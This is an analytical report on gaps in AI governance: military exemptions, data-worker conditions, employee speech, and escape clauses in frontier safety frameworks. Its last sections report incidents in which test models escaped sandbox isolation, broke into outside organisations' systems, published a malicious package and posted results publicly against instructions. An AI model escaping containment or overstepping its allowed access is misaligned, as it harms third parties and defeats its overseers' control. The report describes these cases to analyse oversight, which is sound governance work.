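Military organisations have tried to fill part of this gap with AI principles. The US Defense Department adopted five in February 2020, requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO followed in 2021 with six principles, starting with lawfulness, and the UK's Ministry of Defence published five in 2022, starting with "human-centricity".

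Defence AI does have ethical principles, but the five US ones are about how well the military builds and controls its systems, and they don't rule out any particular use. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, also found weaknesses in the guidance for applying them. The Pentagon's implementation pathway doesn't explain what to do when two principles conflict, which leaves hard ethical judgments to practitioners who may lack the expertise. A guide from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has teams answer whether they have "clearly defined tasks" but gives no criteria for a good answer. An Australian method has a similar gap.

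In the most recent known revisions, NATO kept its six principles when it updated its AI strategy in July 2024, and the UK turned its principles into a detailed internal directive that November. The status of the American principles is less clear. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy with a section on "responsible AI" subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to Defense One (2026), a US defence news site, the section rejects models with ideological "tuning". Yet a Department of the Air Force web page still listed the implementation pathway in March 2026.

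The Pentagon thus seems to have changed what "responsible AI" means without publicly repealing the 2020 principles. Comparing old and new versions would miss this kind of withdrawal, because the old page stays up. The principles still have one firm legal basis in the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which requires AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. The president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive.

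### Have the exempted uses caused harm?

Little documented harm can be traced to these exemptions, but that is weak reassurance because the exempted uses are mostly secret and, in the United States, are left off the lists that would disclose them.

The clearest case where an exemption mattered is the US military's use of AI in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news site NOTUS, describes how this use became controversial in 2026. A civilian agency that used AI for a decision of comparable weight would have to follow the minimum risk practices, or publicly report and justify waiving them. The exemption removes both duties for military operations. Directive 3000.09 doesn't replace these duties. NOTUS found that it lacks specific testing protocols for newer AI. It is also poorly suited to language models that help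 analyse intelligence or suggest targets while an officer makes the decision, because they are not autonomous weapons.

Nobody has shown that the civilian rules would have saved a life in either operation. Publishing a waiver before an attack would be absurd, but the 2024 framework required risk management for high-impact military and intelligence uses without requiring agencies to publish operational details. The need for secrecy alone therefore can't justify having no such rules.

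Existing law did better in a dispute over French telecommunications companies that had kept customers' data on national-security grounds. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 and 2022 that EU law still applied. Vogiatzoglou, who discussed the rulings with Maggiore and colleagues, summarises them as requiring a state to justify its use of the national-security exception. The cases weren't about AI, but surveillance systems depend on this kind of data. Existing law made the government defend its claim before a judge, but it didn't end the practice. The Court of Justice allowed broad retention when a state faced a serious, genuine threat, and in 2021 France's highest administrative court let much of it continue.

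Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, expects the AI Act's exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, is less confident, because oversight usually starts only after a violation and the people affected often can't or won't complain. The French rulings support both views, since the courts did step in, but years after the companies began storing the data.

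Hungary may become a harder test of the AI Act's national-security exemption. In 2025 it criminalised participation in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that this may have breached Article 5 of the Act, and that three civil-liberties organisations urged the European Commission to act against the government. Hungary had not invoked national security, so its critics could point to a specific ban. If it had, they would first have had to prove that a Pride march was not a matter of national security.

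## Data workers and employees

Companies' AI principles rarely mention the people who help make AI systems. Government exemptions, by contrast, mostly concern how a state uses those systems.

Much data work is labelling. Software that detects hate speech learns from thousands of passages that people have read and marked as hateful or harmless. Raters compare two answers from a chatbot and choose the better one, and the developer trains the model on their choices. Moderators remove violent or illegal posts from social media, which also cleans up text that may later become training data. Other workers test a model by trying to provoke harmful answers.

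AI companies buy much of this labour from other firms. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's article for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, identifies at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, based on press reports, union statements and company publications. Some suppliers, such as Sama, hire staff to do the work. Others, such as Clickworker, are online platforms that pay independent contractors per task, and only if the client accepts the result. The list is probably incomplete, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used.

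### OpenAI's contracts in Kenya

For the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages, some describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail. About three dozen workers labelled them, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT.

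OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. The lowest figures in the two accounts are close.

The workers and Sama disagree much more about conditions. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, including for individual sessions. Four interviews can't show how typical these experiences were, so the pay figures, which rest partly on payslips, are better evidence than the accounts of counselling.

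OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling and limited exposure to explicit content. In the same exchange, a spokesperson repeated OpenAI's mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". That mission covers labellers in Nairobi as beneficiaries, but they are not part of the "we" that makes the promise, which OpenAI's policy on raising concerns defines as OpenAI and its subsidiaries (OpenAI, 2026). Google and Meta have also rejected responsibility as employers when data workers went to court, and pointed to their suppliers.

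Sama cancelled all its OpenAI work in February 2022, eight months early. It said that OpenAI's instructions for a separate project, collecting violent and sexual images, had begun to include illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. The cancellation spared the labellers further exposure to explicit content, but most moved to lower-paid work without the $70 monthly bonus for handling it, and others lost their jobs.

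### What supplier codes promise

Companies make most of their promises about contract workers in supplier codes, the rules that suppliers must follow to keep a company's business. OpenAI's current code dates from October 2026 and has a section on data labelling and moderation. Google updated its general supplier code in March 2025 and has separate wellness standards for moderators. Stanford CRFM, which produces an annual index of AI companies' openness, quotes a short commitment on crowd workers from the Claude 4 documentation and the matching clause in Anthropic's supplier contract in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

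| Promise on | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic's quoted clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Wages required by law, and no unpaid work to meet targets | Wages required by law, and equal pay for comparable work | "Fair and ethical compensation", with no figure |
| Disturbing material | Notice, breaks, task rotation or exposure limits, and a right to decline | For some moderators, five hours a day at most, counselling and a way to opt out | Vendors must meet minimum wellbeing standards and "consider" best practices |
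| Organising | Unions, within local law | Unions, within local law | No mention |
| Redress | Direct and anonymous reports to OpenAI | An anonymous complaints channel run by the supplier | No mention |

OpenAI and Google both name the right to join a union, which older codes of conduct in other industries often left out. Their promises on pay are weaker. A promise to pay what the law requires does not help workers who have no legal minimum wage, as is the case for many data workers. Independent contractors in the United States, for example, have no right to a minimum wage. OpenAI's code partly addresses this by forbidding suppliers to use platforms or subcontractors to avoid their legal obligations, but a supplier that correctly classifies its workers as contractors can still pay them very little.

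The promises on disturbing material are much more detailed, but some have a narrow scope. Google's general code lists chemical, biological, physical and ergonomic hazards but doesn't mention distressing content. The April 2024 version of its moderation standards does. Under those standards, individual counselling sessions should last at least 45 minutes and be available on every shift, and support should continue for six months after a moderator leaves. A footnote limits these protections to people with "badge access or systems access at Google", so someone who labels similar images on a supplier's own platform may not be covered. The standards also leave suppliers "solely responsible" for running the work safely.

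If OpenAI's current code had applied in Kenya in 2021, Sama would have had to set reasonable targets, let workers refuse harmful tasks without retaliation and provide counselling "where needed". The workers could also have complained directly to OpenAI. The code would probably not have raised their basic pay, because it leaves wage levels to the law.

The codes also bind the supplier much more than the buyer. In 2024 Google ended a contract with Appen, whose workers were training the model now called Gemini. A year earlier, US workers on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and union-backed organising. Google said it ended the contract for efficiency, and Silva doesn't show that the rise was the reason. Even if it had been, Google would not have broken its supplier code, which requires Appen to respect union rights but doesn't require Google to keep buying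 from a supplier whose workers have used them.

### Have conditions improved?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 still shows low pay, although the surveys are small and their samples are not random. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. Employers provided health insurance to 23%. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers were probably more likely to answer.

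WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 data workers in Kenya, carried out with the Data Labelers Association, a local workers' group. After adjustment for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, reached what WageIndicator calls a living tariff, which adds the costs of self-employment, such as internet access and insurance, to ordinary living expenses. On these figures, a supplier could keep Google's and OpenAI's promises on pay while most of its workers earned too little to cover their costs. The survey took place just after Meta ended a contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs, which may have affected who answered and how worried they were.

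Support for workers who see disturbing material is also patchy. A labeller and association official told AFP (2025) of spending whole days outlining wounds on images of dead people without any mental health support. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers from 134 Kenyan data workers and reports low pay and a lack of compensation for exposure to graphic content. One co-author belongs to Techworker Community Africa, a Nairobi group. Kenya doesn't regulate data annotation, according to AFP, so these workers can't easily rely on the law.

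Outside audits can lead to improvements in working conditions that a company's own code does not. In its *Crowd Code of Ethics*, Appen says it will "strive" to pay above the minimum wage. Fairwork, a research project that scores digital platforms on working conditions, interviews workers and managers and checks what happens in practice. Fairwork (2025) gave Appen 4 points out of 10, including credit for paying the local minimum wage. Appen made 15 changes while working with Fairwork, such as extending therapy for moderators and ending some screen monitoring. Appen told SOMO that all its contributors now earn at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage.

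Fairwork has assessed four of the suppliers on Silva's list. All scored below 5, none guaranteed a living wage, and only one protected freedom of association. Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, told SOMO that the evaluation was "overly subjective" in key areas and that the company's safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. It has also settled lawsuits accusing it of underpaying and misclassifying contractors, according to media reports cited in The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key* (2025), though a settlement doesn't establish that the accusations were true.

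Most developers publish too little for anybody to check their suppliers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which covers what data workers earn, where they live and what protections they have. Anthropic received no point for it because it gave no information on pay, although the scorers acknowledged that it had disclosed a good deal about protections. A company could have earned the point by admitting that it didn't know how its data workers were treated. The average score across all indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the researchers had changed many indicators, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

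### Why pay is the weak point

Companies can't plausibly say that they overlooked the problem. Microsoft identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions when it assessed the human-rights effects of its AI supply chain, and Google has guidelines on the ethical sourcing of data work.

Cost doesn't explain the Kenyan case well. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total, enough for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Doubling the workers' take-home pay of $2 an hour would have cost about $32,000 before tax. Less than a year after the work ended, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion. Cost is a better explanation today because the sums are larger. Google reportedly accounted for $150 million of Scale AI's revenue before the two companies parted in 2025.

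Legal liability may matter as much. When a US court decides whether a client is jointly responsible for a contractor's workers, it looks partly at who controls their pay and conditions. A company that fixed a wage in its supplier code would give those workers evidence against it. This would explain why codes refer to "applicable law" instead of naming an amount. It doesn't explain as well why OpenAI is willing to regulate breaks, quotas and monitoring in detail, since those rules also suggest control.

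### What employees are free to say

Staff at AI companies earn far more than labellers, but their employers have limited what they can say in public. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

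OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anybody's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. While the terms were in force, OpenAI's public commitments stayed the same, but a private contract discouraged the people who knew most about a possible breach from talking about it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked AI companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly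 protects reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. It also forbids retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An engineer on another team who reports a privacy failure has to rely on general whistleblower law, as does a contract worker who sees something alarming while rating a model's answers.

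Protection in the European Union is broader. The AI Act brings breaches of its rules under the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers contractors, subcontractors and suppliers as well as employees. In limited circumstances the directive also protects people who go to the press, for instance if they reported a problem to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time.

OpenAI's 2026 policy goes further than California requires in some respects. It covers everyone who provides services to the company, allows them to report to any outside authority without notice, and forbids retaliation for raising safety concerns of any size in good faith. But it lists unauthorised disclosure, including media leaks, as misconduct, so outside the EU it doesn't grant the letter's request about going public. It also asks contract staff to take concerns to their own employer first, unless an OpenAI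 employee is involved or there is an emergency. OpenAI's later supplier code is less restrictive on this point, since it forbids suppliers to discourage anyone from reporting directly to OpenAI.

AI ethics principles almost never promise staff the freedom to raise concerns. Only two of the guidelines that Hagendorff compared covered whistleblower protection, and neither Google's AI principles nor OpenAI's 2018 charter mentions it. Anthropic made such a promise in the October 2024 version of its frontier safety framework. Staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously, and the company promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The non-disparagement commitment did not mention crowd workers.

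### Could principles for users have covered workers?

*Politics by Automatic Means?*, a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that AI ethics has concentrated on how AI affects people as citizens and consumers, "but not as workers". On this view, principles deal with privacy, transparency and discrimination because the people who wrote them took the organisation of work for granted. The paper supports this with a literature search that returned 2,922 results for "AI ethics", 58 of which it counts as being about work and employment. But those 58 came from a subset of 309 social-science publications that also matched the word "work", so the contrast is weaker than it looks. The claim also fits company principles better than government documents, which often discuss unemployment.

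Privacy and safety are not inherently limited to customers, so some of those principles could cover workers with little change in wording. If a company promises to respect "people's" privacy rather than "users'" privacy, the promise also limits how it monitors the people who label its data. A principle of avoiding harm could include the harm of reading about child abuse for nine hours a day. Transparency could include publishing the names of suppliers and what they pay workers.

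Fairness, in the usual sense of equal treatment, is harder to extend. It does help with one problem Fairwork found, that crowdworkers in poorer countries face worse conditions than those in richer ones even when they do the same tasks for the same client. But a company that paid every labeller in the world $1.32 an hour would meet that standard. Whether $1.32 is too little depends on what people need to live on and how the labeller, the supplier and the developer should divide the $12.50, and a ban on discrimination doesn't settle either question. A principle could settle them only if it specified a wage or committed the developer to paying suppliers enough to cover one.

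## Rules that exempt the developer: internal use, thresholds and escape clauses

A usage policy binds whoever sends requests to a finished product. Developers start using a model themselves before they finish it, when there are no customers for the policy to bind. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems.

Companies have good reasons to use a model internally before releasing it, one being that staff can find faults that planned tests miss before customers run into them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which a limited group inside the company used under monitoring. The model was instructed to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access,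 built new tests from what had gone wrong, then restored limited use.

A new model is valuable to its developer because it can write code and run experiments while competitors can't use it. Filters that stop the public from getting help with weapons take time to build, and the company may see little need for them among its own staff.

But a model used inside the company can reach things that a customer's model can't, including the code and data for the next model. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the near-term risk of sabotage by AI is greatest with systems that major AI companies use extensively in-house, since these could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence on whether they are safe. Staff may also have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. The policy recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer have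 an internal usage policy, with controls that even the chief executive can't get around. But Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Which frameworks cover internal use

The table compares what four companies' frontier safety frameworks required at this stage. Google DeepMind's and Meta's entries stop in 2025.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
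|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: "deployment" meant release outside the company | 2025: major agents used only internally are in scope |
| Anthropic | 2024: access controls and monitoring, in place of the intensive testing required for public release | 2026: a public analysis when an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: safeguards mainly against misuse after release and theft | 2025: a safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
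| Meta | No framework before 2025 | 2025: access limited to a small group if a model reaches the higher risk levels |

The later rules cover more, but their requirements depend on the type of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) at two levels, High and Critical. At the High level, only cybersecurity explicitly triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, during large-scale internal use. A model reaches High on self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineering assistant. The safeguard listed for that level is security controls, which mostly protect the model and the company's systems. This is odd, because speeding up OpenAI's own research is an internal use by definition. The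 gap is smaller if the model can also act alone for long stretches, since OpenAI may then require a report on its safeguards against misalignment.

A forum post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misalignment in internal use but criticized the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

Under its current rule, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that a model meets this description, no matter how long staff have already been using it.

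In an earlier change, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Eight days after the change, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the standard's main concern was large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one hardly changed that risk. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that the company was also adjusting the standard to what it could meet.

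### What the law adds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers that earn over $500 million a year, according to the website TensorFeed. These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also review the risks before they use a model extensively in-house, and regularly send a state emergency office a summary of any assessment of internal use. The public can't read these summaries, and the public report is due only when the developer releases a model.

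Signatories to the European Union's code of practice commit to assessing and reducing the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the AI Act behind the code doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before someone places it on the EU market, so a model that never leaves the company may not be covered by the Act at all. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

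These laws have led companies to keep two sets of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while its older framework sets out the company's own approach and uses a different definition of catastrophic risk. The older framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, but California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A disaster that killed 500 people would count under the law and fall below the company's own threshold. Anthropic also handles the legal definitions in separate documents. Anyone who reads only a company's better-known voluntary framework will therefore underestimate what California law requires of it.

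### A threshold above every existing model

The White House commitments of July 2023 show how much a threshold can exclude. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release, to publish reports on what the models could and couldn't do, and to protect unreleased models from theft. Under a scope clause, any promise about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. The clause's examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

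The clause excluded all models already released and later ones that only matched them. On a literal reading, a company that released a model as good as GPT-4 a year later had no duty under the commitments to test it. The word "overall" also mattered, because a specialised model could be much better than GPT-4 at designing pathogens and still be weaker in general. Eight more companies, including Salesforce and Palantir, joined the original seven that September. Several of them weren't building models at that level, so the model-specific promises required almost nothing of them.

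Part of this has an innocent explanation, since a company can't run pre-release tests on a model it has already released, and officials were mostly worried about future models. But that doesn't cover the promise to report on models' limits, because a company can publish such a report on an existing model at any time. The reporting promise also applied only to public releases. The model-specific commitment that dealt most directly with the period before release was the promise to protect unreleased models, which most directly protected the company's own property.

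### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Frontier safety frameworks usually state when a developer would stop development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development and provisions for updating the policies as common features of developers' policies. Several frameworks also let the developer depart from its commitments if competitors don't take the same precautions.

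OpenAI's escape clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. For example, refusing to help a legitimate biologist would not stop a terrorist who could already get the same help elsewhere.

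The conditions are better than none, but they let the least careful company set the minimum level of safeguards for the rest. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a rival releases an equally capable model at 3. OpenAI may drop to 4 if it judges that one more weakly guarded model adds little risk. Another company with the same clause may then do the same, and can justify it more easily because two such models are already available. No company with the clause can go below the rival's 3.

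OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judges whether safeguards are sufficient, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in every ordinary decision. OpenAI must announce a change and stay ahead of the rival only when it makes a formal adjustment. But it measures the High level for biology against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't change that threshold.

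Meta's 2025 framework was more flexible because its threshold depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Once a rival's model could do the same thing, Meta's own model might not cross the threshold. This works like an escape clause, but because it is part of the threshold's definition, Meta would have nothing to announce. Meta's reason was that a company should be judged on the danger it adds. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the recommended measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because some measures do society little good if only one company applies them.

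Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would bring its models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever competitors did, although earlier versions of its policy warned that it might loosen the rules if rivals ignored similar ones. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 made that exception the basis of the policy. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its firm promises to delay are in an appendix and apply only to "highly capable" models. On the day of the rewrite, Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its limits on military use, and the company kept those limits.

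| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

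The last situation is the one most people worry about, and probably the most likely. The term "highly capable" narrows the promises further. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably include automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define.

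Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes but wasn't at the company when it adopted the old commitments, now considers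 the strategy of making specific commitments an error.

The collective action argument is serious, and people with no stake in Anthropic accept it. But any company that simply wanted to keep selling would make the same argument. A company that believed it from the start could have avoided the confusion by publishing a conditional promise in 2023. Anthropic's promise sounded unconditional, and the company presumably got some credit for that from staff, customers and regulators.

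### Who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic publishes the new text, with a list of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect. The policy has had nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. Anthropic says it revises the policy so often because it keeps learning about capabilities, risks and what other developers do.

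At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides or names someone else to decide. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework gives no notice period. OpenAI calls it a living document and reviews it at least once a year because, it says, the technology and the field's experience keep changing. Google DeepMind and Meta gave much the same reason for expecting to revise their frameworks.

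None of these companies gives outsiders a vote or promises advance warning like Larkfield's imaginary 60 days. California's law helps somewhat by requiring a company to publish its justification for a material change within 30 days, but the change can already be in force by then.

### Tests that reached real systems

The incidents of 2026 happened during testing, the stage these rules cover least well. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It later found a fourth incident, from January, and published a fuller assessment in September. An outside partner had built all the tests, in which the models had to break into a fictional target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the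 connection open. The models ran without the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real internet was part of the simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing the task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no aims beyond the assigned exercise. It searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, found none as severe, and gave METR wide access to investigate independently.

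The framework in force in January 2026 called for access controls and monitoring during safety testing, under its ASL-3 rules. Those rules addressed people misusing a model, chiefly to make chemical or biological weapons, and not a model that attacks strangers' computers on its own. The version that replaced it in February does address models acting on their own, but it deals with catastrophic sabotage and with models "deployed" inside the company. A test before release isn't clearly a deployment, and the harm was far below what Anthropic means by catastrophic. The current policy has no specific rule on isolating test environments or on the firms that build them. Anthropic set requirements for such firms afterwards, in a separate post published on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

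OpenAI's first disclosed break-in also happened during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI reduced the safeguards deliberately, because its framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that testers can see its full abilities. The framework mentions isolation and limits on internet access only as examples of possible safeguards.

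In August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. It acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. One upcoming model, Astra, looked as if it might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was the company's first model to do so.

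This time the framework clearly applied. It requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and it calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI stopped part of the work but let some Astra training continue under stricter security. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that satisfied the rule, because the 2025 framework left the Critical standard undefined. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. In August the company wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

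OpenAI paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time on training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. The 2025 framework covers a model at that stage only if it is a significant agent in internal use, or if OpenAI forecasts that it could pose a severe risk during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework for this.

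In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a review that a model must now pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The first review fills the gap that the 2023 framework left, but OpenAI introduced it after the harm had occurred. Because the review is not yet in the framework, OpenAI can drop it without amending that document.

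These pauses weaken the claim that no company can reasonably stop alone, since OpenAI did so twice in two months and reported great cost and delay. But each pause lasted about two weeks, and Anthropic's argument is about a delay with no end date.

Anthropic probably didn't have to report its incidents under California's law. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public learned about the four break-ins because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found.

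### Rules addressed to the model

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that sets rules for its AI models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a report in the education technology magazine THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If the models in the summer's tests had followed that last rule, the companies would have had much less to disclose.

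In the institutional grammar applied earlier to Larkfield's promise, the responsible actor here is the model. The reported rules require nothing from Microsoft directly, though a model can accept shutdown only if someone has the authority and the means to order one, and can follow the code only if Microsoft trains it to and checks the result. None of this had started when the draft came out. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described duties for companies, but only as advice. He argued that they should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

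A code for models can cover internal use better than a usage policy does, because a trained model keeps its habits wherever it runs, including in the developer's own laboratory. The code can't cover what the developer does to the model, such as retraining it or removing its safeguards for a test. Anthropic, which has published a constitution describing how Claude should behave, plans to partly address this gap. Once its models reach the threshold for automated AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, training that departs from the constitution. Anthropic would still be checking its own staff.

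## Creators, energy and water, and market power

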